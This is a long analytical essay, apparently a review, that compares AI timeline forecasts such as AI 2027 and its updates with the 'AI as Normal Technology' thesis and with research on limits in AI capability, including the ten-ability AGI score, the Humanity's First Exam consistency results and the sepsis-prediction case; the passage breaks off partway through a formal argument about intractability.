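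The dates then moved closer again. The group had begun forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. The three judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

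Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They see a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was then the earliest of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

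Their main evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an AI evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The finding is also directly relevant to the assumption about the speed-up before full automation, which had pushed the dates back in December 2025.

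Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of projecting the new data forward:

- A straight-line projection of research judgment gives a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027.
- A projection of how much of Anthropic's research its AI has automated gives late 2027.
- A projection of staff estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

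These dates are close together, but the methods behind them are far from independent, because they rely heavily on evidence from the same few months at one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central number. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that there might be modelling errors, and could not determine why their earlier model had missed the acceleration. The update is good evidence that AI research has sped up, but weaker evidence for a particular year. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

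### Are experiments the limit?

Many critics think that limited computing power for experiments will slow progress much more than Kokotajlo and Lifland allow. One version of the argument uses Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If such tasks take 10% of researchers' time today, automating everything else can make research at most ten times faster.

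Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes researchers keep running the same experiments. Even if implementing experiments takes half of all research time and AI can't speed it up at all, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. They also expect AI workers to catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop failed runs early and find smaller versions of the same test. The reply is logically sound, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on how much better than people AI can become at choosing experiments.

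A deeper version of the objection concerns diminishing returns. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each improvement takes more work, while better AI supplies more and better workers. Economic models of this race use a number $r$, the number of times AI labour doubles in value for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Each new doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last, done by workers who are $2^r$ times as productive, so it takes

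$$2^{\,1-r}$$

times as long. If $r$ is 1, every doubling takes equally long and progress holds steady. Above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips, and below 1 it slows down.

Kokotajlo and Lifland work backwards from their own estimates to get an $r$ of about 4, which would make each doubling take an eighth as long as the one before. The economic modeller Tom Davidson estimated $r$ at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. The later figure would make each doubling only about 13% shorter than the one before. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, think $r$ is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. Whether $r$ is 4 or 1 affects the forecast far more than any of the survey results.

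Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their high value by arguing that Davidson mostly measures how many fewer resources an existing ability now requires. They also want to count new abilities, since old methods might never have reached some of them, however many resources they used. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish a value of 4 because, as they concede, such gains are harder to measure.

Outside forecasters were much more cautious in 2025. METR (2025) reported their estimates of the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median expert gave 20.5%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 18%.

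The November evidence gives some reason to doubt this caution. Cotra calculates that if experiments matter as much as labour, researchers must be working four to nine times faster to double the overall pace of progress, and perhaps ten times faster once the easy ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. Anyone who thinks experiments tightly limit progress must therefore either accept that AI is already speeding up researchers enormously or doubt METR's estimate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

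### Can a machine learn research judgment?

Researchers often call the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments "research taste". Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that scoring such open-ended work could be a "huge conceptual blocker". They answer that much coding work is also hard to score, such as writing secure, clean code that does what a manager intended, and that whatever worked for coding may also work for research. They still give a 30% chance that the step from coder to researcher needs a scientific advance, which might take people 2 to 15 years without AI help.

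Some newer evidence supports their view. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. However, the tests used tasks with checkable answers, so they leave out much of what makes taste hard to train.

The later milestones need taste far beyond the human range. In the survey of eight friends, the median answer was that a company full of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times faster than one full of its median researchers, with a factor of 3.25 coming from taste. A superintelligent AI researcher must exceed the best person by twice the taste gap on a logarithmic scale, or 3.25 squared. This factor of about 10 raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The differences among people suggest that the best human researcher is not at a natural ceiling, but they can't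 show how far above that researcher the ceiling is. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their reasoning on this point "highly speculative".

### Fitting curves to a short record

The date of the first milestone originally depended on a curve fitted to time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons had been doubling regularly, and the forecast allowed for the doublings to get faster. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at a minute or a day.

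The physicist and blogger titotal criticised the original model at length in 2025. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, called the criticisms excellent but objected that titotal held a forecast to the standards of a physics model. Lifland had already changed the model after earlier feedback, and AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records that this noticeably lengthened his timelines. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were writing that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

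They now prefer to project coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every $d$ months, so the wait for an Automated Coder is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{end}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. These estimates give 21 months, or May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff, gives September 2027. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study whose estimates METR suspected were too low, gives May 2029.

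This is an improvement because the logarithm limits the effect of a bad guess about the end point. Raising the end point from 20 to 40 adds only about five months. The formula still assumes that the doublings continue at the same pace, and the surveys used to estimate that pace covered only seven months.

### Replacing researchers and replacing everyone else

An AI could qualify as a superhuman AI researcher without being able to do any other job. The November update defines this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is much closer to AGI in the usual sense, and Lifland and colleagues describe it as able to automate all white-collar work.

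Kokotajlo and Lifland think a system that is extremely good at AI research will already have many of the skills that other mental work needs. They therefore estimate that extending superintelligence from AI research to every mental task takes only about half as much progress as getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. They offer little evidence for this beyond their own expectation. Jagged capability is a reason to doubt it, since much of a lawyer's or manager's work provides far less to train on than AI research does.

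Erdil and Barnett argue that companies might even automate much ordinary work before they automate AI research, because the research needs a broad set of abilities. They also expect most of AI's economic value to come from wide use across the economy, and cite estimates that research and development explains only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually come from outside research, but still expect AI research to be automated first. AI companies have strong reasons to automate it and easy access to the data, and the work needs mainly mental skills. So far, the evidence from coding supports the order Kokotajlo and Lifland expect.

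Replacing people with AI is also unusually easy at an AI company, which owns the model, knows how it works and can reorganize its teams around it. An accounting firm would have to give the system access to its clients' records and find someone to sign the accounts. The forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI concern what such a system could do, so even a correct forecast would not establish how many accountants the system would replace.

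## AI as Normal Technology: limits that lie in institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* addresses questions such as whether a capable system would replace accountants, and how soon. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, published the essay twelve days after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform an economy, but only as people and organisations change how they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

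### From a method to an economy

*AI as Normal Technology* borrows from an older theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider growth in use, which sometimes happens only after laws and customs change. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each of these stages its own measure and "speed limits".

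| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of whether users work better | Unreliable output and the last details of a usable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Learning to use the tool, and safety |
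| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Rapid progress at one stage does not guarantee rapid progress at the next. A model can do well on a benchmark such as the bar exam, but practicing law involves more than answering exam questions. A law firm needs a product that doesn't invent court cases, lawyers who know when to check it, and perhaps a new way of charging clients.

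Slow adoption can also hold back the technology. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn from use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on the road to make the cars safe, but needed safe cars to get that experience.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as judging the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the network design behind language models. The essay attributes much of this lag to safety, because it is hard to foresee everything a complicated model might do. Regulators add further limits. After the 2010 "Flash Crash", in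 which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs on trading.

### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released it in 2018 after it did well in the company's own tests. They write that in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the study behind the example and covered 38,455 hospitalisations.

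One of the inputs to the AI sepsis-detection tool was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This helped the tool identify sepsis in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect it. But a warning that depends on the prescription comes after the doctor already suspects sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool did no better than chance on data from before patients received treatment or tests.

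The sepsis example only partly fits the essay's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor blame errors that are hard to catch in complex models, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original tool was a form of logistic regression, one of the simple old techniques that they say cautious fields prefer. Caution also did not slow the tool's spread to hundreds of hospitals, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025, three years after Epic released a better version. Institutional slowness is therefore not always a safeguard, because it can also keep a poor tool in use.

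Better technology did help. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits. They measured the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The original ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the new version ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

Even so, false alerts remain common, mostly because sepsis is rare. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at three Boston-area hospitals without adjusting it locally. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 33 patients developed sepsis, and the tool flagged 20 of them. It also flagged about 120 of the other 967, or six false alerts for every true one. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the predictions hour by hour,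 as staff experience them, the ratio rose to 24 to one.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation of this practice, the sepsis tool became almost useless, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later correct one. The new version also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before any blood count was available. A more accurate model would reduce the false alerts, but it still couldn't use a blood test that the laboratory hadn't run. The tool was therefore limited both by its model and by how the hospital worked.

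### What they forecast, and what they don't

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually involve specifying what an AI should do or supervising it. He compares this with the Industrial Revolution, which redefined almost all work. An accountant might spend less time preparing accounts and more time deciding what they must cover, then checking and signing them. He also expects generative AI to mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now. Over a few decades, the internet destroyed some professions but assisted most, and had only small effects on productivity.

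The thesis predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood this point. They also deny that "normal" means dull or predictable. Chatbot companions, for example, surprised most observers. They present their scenario as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, and they don't claim to know what comes after it.

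*AI as Normal Technology* makes one strong claim about capability, that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. It argues that human ability has always depended on tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that this makes the claim true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. Teams of a person and a computer once beat the best chess computers, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

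Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because fast calculation decides the game, whereas people already do most real tasks nearly as well as they can be done. Protein structure prediction is a good counterexample because, according to the critique, human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI's recent mathematical proofs also suggest that chess is less unusual than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

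### Why there is no halfway position

Narayanan and Kapoor think that taking a midpoint between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* rarely works, because the two give different accounts of cause and effect. In *AI 2027*, sufficiently capable machines overcome whatever obstacles they meet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, benefits and harms arise only when someone deploys AI, and many people can influence how that happens. Averaging a forecast of 2028 with one of 2055 gives 2041, but neither account gives any reason to expect a transformation in that year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

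Narayanan and Kapoor describe their core thesis as almost tautological. But the fact that AI has to be deployed before it affects society doesn't tell us how long deployment takes. To conclude that it will take "decades", they need two more premises: that the limits outside the AI itself change slowly, and that capable AI cannot loosen them.

There is decent evidence that institutions change slowly. Air traffic control in the United States still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also argues that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most work, so AI often improves steps that were not bottlenecks. In fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more arguments, leaving society no better off.

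*The Installation Trap*, a newsletter post about health care, cites a Stanford study of 51 company AI projects in which 77% of the hardest challenges involved things other than the AI itself, such as managing change and redesigning processes. The figure supports the first premise, but it describes today's AI and provides little evidence about whether a far more capable system could do much of the redesigning.

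### The missing quadrant

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the position while announcing STABL, a non-profit laboratory that will study bottlenecks to AI's effects. They chart views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and the other for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues call the view that scores high only on potential technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They attribute it to many AI executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI development because they see few other defences. They also criticise people who take only the bottlenecks seriously for treating existing professions and rules as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are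 safer than human drivers. They place themselves in the quadrant that scores high on both axes, which they consider sparsely populated. Their view is therefore not a compromise, which would be in the middle of the chart.

The views differ on the bottleneck of clinical trials. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while a defender of existing institutions assumes slow trials rule this out. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents researchers from using computer simulations for some of the testing, and how regulators could change their procedures.

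The time this could save depends on why a trial is slow. Better administration could shorten the wait for approvals. But to learn whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, researchers must wait five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. AI might help find such a sign, and regulators would then have to decide whether to accept it.

The restatement differs from the 2025 version in emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor had written little about recursive self-improvement, which they thought was far off. Kapoor and colleagues now take it seriously enough to test for it regularly, although their first tests suggest that AI cannot yet do open-ended research. They also stress that institutions need serious reform. None of their four main theses gives a number of years, so they commit to less about timing than the 2025 version did with "decades".

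### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disputes the premise that AI cannot loosen the limits around it. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. The resulting systems would be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI cannot remove an external limit by improving its own design. Both replies are too general to settle much, because bottlenecks differ.

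AI is already loosening one of these limits, the time it takes to turn a method into a product. The 2025 essay argued that products need much more than a good model, citing social media recommendation systems, which still required something like a million lines of ordinary code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that AI now writes much of that sort of code, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Product development has therefore become faster partly because the methods improved.

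*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a general division of product-development bottlenecks between AI and people. AI gets those caused by too little information, too much material or poor methods, while people keep those that depend on lived experience, unusual behaviour or interpretation shaped by motives. The paper maintains that no foreseeable AI could remove the second group, a strong claim given how often similar ones have failed. It warns more convincingly that AI is rapidly absorbing the junior work through which people develop the judgment these bottlenecks require.

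AI might also get around slow institutions without changing them. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs, which classes Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", describes a rival worry that businesses built around AI from the start will outcompete existing firms. A new bookkeeping company, for example, has no old routines to change. This possibility seems to deserve more attention than a superintelligence that overpowers every obstacle, because it requires only ordinary competition. New firms would have less of an advantage in medicine, where a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one.

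Attackers face even fewer institutional limits. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their case for calm about misuse is instead that society can strengthen its defences. A reader can therefore accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still expect some harms to arrive quickly.

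### How fast people are adopting AI

By the simplest measure, AI adoption has been very fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organisations had adopted AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compared ChatGPT with earlier consumer technologies in the United States. If the historical trend had continued, ChatGPT would have reached 10% of the population after about eight years and 30% after about ten and a half. Weekly use reached 10% in roughly two years and 30% in roughly two and a half.

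Narayanan and Kapoor object that these figures count people who have tried AI but don't measure how much they rely on it. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The associated estimate put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing that gain by the share of hours implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive.

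They also cite ChatGPT's reasoning models, which fewer than 1% of users used on a given day nearly a year after release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This suggests that developers can remove some barriers to adoption quite suddenly by changing the product, without waiting for people's habits to change.

Epoch AI agrees that most people don't use the best systems intensively, though it estimates that the average amount of text processed per user grew more than tenfold in 2024. AI has reached people faster than earlier technologies did, but it is much less clear that organisations have reorganised around it any faster. The data on working hours predate agents that can carry out long assignments.

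### Speed, scale and direction

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathetically reviews the case for scepticism. He divides the superintelligence forecast into the claims that AI will automate AI research, that this will produce systems far better than people, and that those systems will transform the world. Each claim has a direction and a speed. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that these things will happen more slowly, more unevenly or on a smaller scale. None of these arguments is decisive, he adds, so sceptics should allow that the faster forecast might be right.

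This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats slow adoption as a reason to ignore AI. If hospitals take thirty years to reorganise around machines that outperform doctors, medicine will still have changed completely. But speed matters a great deal to the people involved, since a profession can shrink largely through retirement over thirty years but not over three. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute part of the direction forecasters expect AI to take, because they reject the usual idea of superintelligence altogether. Williams concedes more to the forecasters on that point than they do.

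### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in capability should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. This is consistent with their thesis, which concerns what happens after a breakthrough, but it means that most of the evidence people argue about cannot be used to test the thesis.

Economic statistics are more relevant, though so far they don't show which of the rival views is right. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI brings abnormal risks, agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) that average economic growth and unemployment below 5% fitted the thesis. But *AI 2027* did not predict a transformed economy by May 2026 either.

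The essay's predictions about human ability are easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that by May 2026 AI was about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and that a simple projection had it catching up by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The critique cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually won debates against people, but people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the result doesn't settle whether the prediction is right. If either prediction failed, it would weaken their account of human ability but leave their argument about slow institutions largely unaffected.

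The best test of that argument is the delay between a capability and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, to warn when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. Suppose it showed in 2027 that agents could do nearly all of an accountant's work reliably. If most accounting firms had replaced their staff by 2030, without any major reform of the rules, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. It would also be strong evidence if hospitals soon let new models choose treatments without a doctor's approval. Self-improving AI would not refute the thesis by itself, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it would make them more likely to be wrong.

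One difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor offer their thesis as both a forecast and advice. They write that many limits on AI's power are external "and should be". If competition pushed hospitals to drop human review, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored good advice, but their forecast of slow change in high-stakes work would still have failed.

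## A score across ten mental abilities: limits that lie in the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor place most of AI's limits in the institutions that use it. Other researchers look for limits in the machine itself. Engineers can remove a limit specific to one design by changing the design, but a limit on learning from data would affect every system that learns from examples, and a limit on computation would affect any machine.

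### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for finding such limits one ability at a time. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental skills. Its co-authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about AGI claims, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the test.

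That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, comes from more than a century of mental testing. Psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well, and sorted the groups into broad abilities. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities, wrote tasks for each, and made each ability worth ten points out of 100.

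| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
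| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, mostly because of gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. The score for storing new memories stayed at zero.

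No healthy adult has this profile of full marks in mathematics and no memory of yesterday, so abilities that go together in people need not go together in a machine. The test leaves out physical skills and specialist knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict automation, so even a score of 100 would not mean a system could replace an accountant.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand against the task descriptions, but graders may disagree, and the total would not be strictly comparable with the published scores. Because the 57% score is for GPT-5, a model from 2025, newer evidence on particular abilities is a better guide to current systems.

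### Two systems with the same total

A total score can hide the limit that matters for a job. Suppose a job has ten steps, each needing a different ability, and one failed step ruins the result. Suppose also that the score for an ability is the chance of completing its step, and that failures are independent. A system that scores 90% on every ability has the same 90% total as one that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on storing memories, but the first would complete the job about 35% of the time and the second never would.

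| | Job that needs all ten abilities | Job that needs no stored memories | All ten, with perfect external notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| Uneven system | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The even system completes the full job about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), and the uneven system never completes it. With a perfect set of notes, the uneven system always succeeds, while the even one barely improves. Even notes that supply the right fact only 35% of the time are enough for the uneven system to do as well as the even one.

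Real scores are shares of a test passed, not chances of completing a step, and real failures tend to come in clusters. Still, the example shows why a forecaster needs the whole profile. A single zero can make a system useless for a job, and raising that one score can quickly make the system excellent at it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a 90% total but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

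Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points for it, even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with alternatives such as the geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root:

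$$G=(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)^{1/n}$$

In a geometric mean, one zero makes the whole result zero, so strengths elsewhere cannot make up for it. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 in the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average is 43.8, but the paper gives a geometric mean of only 1.9, which is above zero only because the calculation evidently replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The geometric mean exposes a missing ability better than the ordinary average does. However, it penalizes a gap that a notebook could fill as heavily as one that nothing could fill, so a forecaster can't use it to tell which limits will last.

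### Why the models could not remember

A language model's weights usually stay fixed once its developers release it. During a conversation, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, but that text is gone when a new conversation begins. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' example tasks, the system must format a balance sheet according to a standard that people discussed earlier in the week. An accountant would remember the discussion, but the model has no record of it unless other software saved it.

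Developers work around this mainly by giving models very long context windows or letting them search a store of documents and past conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that build up information over days or weeks. They consider finding facts in a database no substitute for learning from experience.

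Whether a workaround counts depends on the question. A psychologist who wants to know what abilities a system has would not count a notebook as memory, but a forecaster may not care how the system gets the balance sheet right. Workarounds can also be very effective. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning. But notes are much better at storing facts than skills. An employee gains more than notes from a year in a job, because practice also changes how they do the work.

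The missing ability, usually called continual learning, is to keep learning while people use the system. Nothing about learning from data rules this out, because training consists of changing weights in response to data. The difficulty is doing it safely and cheaply after release, without overwriting what the model has already learned. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience. They treat continual learning as an unsolved engineering problem, so the zero is evidence of a limit in the current design but gives no reason to think the next design will share it.

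### Easy questions, asked more than once

A system can also have an ability and fail to use it reliably. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

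The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variations, the average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of this fall is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. The result still matters to anyone who wants to leave a system unsupervised, because most jobs consist of many small steps.

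The same five models scored 100% when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a success in any of four tries. The models can therefore do the tasks, but they don't do them every time. Developers might reduce this problem with better training or by having a system check its own answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to the public. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots and doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. A score of 100% is also not the human average, because the tasks only had to be ones that a majority of people can do.

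Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text, which suggests that models often make the mistake when they take in the picture, before they start to reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

A model has scored higher than people on some visual questions, though. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about the positions of objects, including after something in the scene has moved. On real images, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. Its lead was largest on questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, where it scored 85.6% to people's 71.3%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right on 84% of the questions where the movement didn't change the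 answer, but on only 68.5% of those where it did. On simulated scenes, people beat all the base models. The people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough.

These results make it unlikely that machines face a fundamental limit in seeing. A limit that applied to all machines, or to all learning from data, should not disappear when the task changes from counting mugs to estimating distances. The weakness more likely comes from how current models process images and what their developers trained them on.

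### A proof about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim of a limit on learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from human data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size $n = 300$, a method that needs $n^3$ steps takes 27 million steps, while one that needs $2^n$ takes about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

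Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists. She only has to find that program, which must not exceed a set length.

The program doesn't have to be good. For each situation $s$, people might show some set of behaviours $B_s$ out of all possible behaviours $B$. The program $A$ must pick one of the human behaviours slightly more often than random guessing would:

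$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

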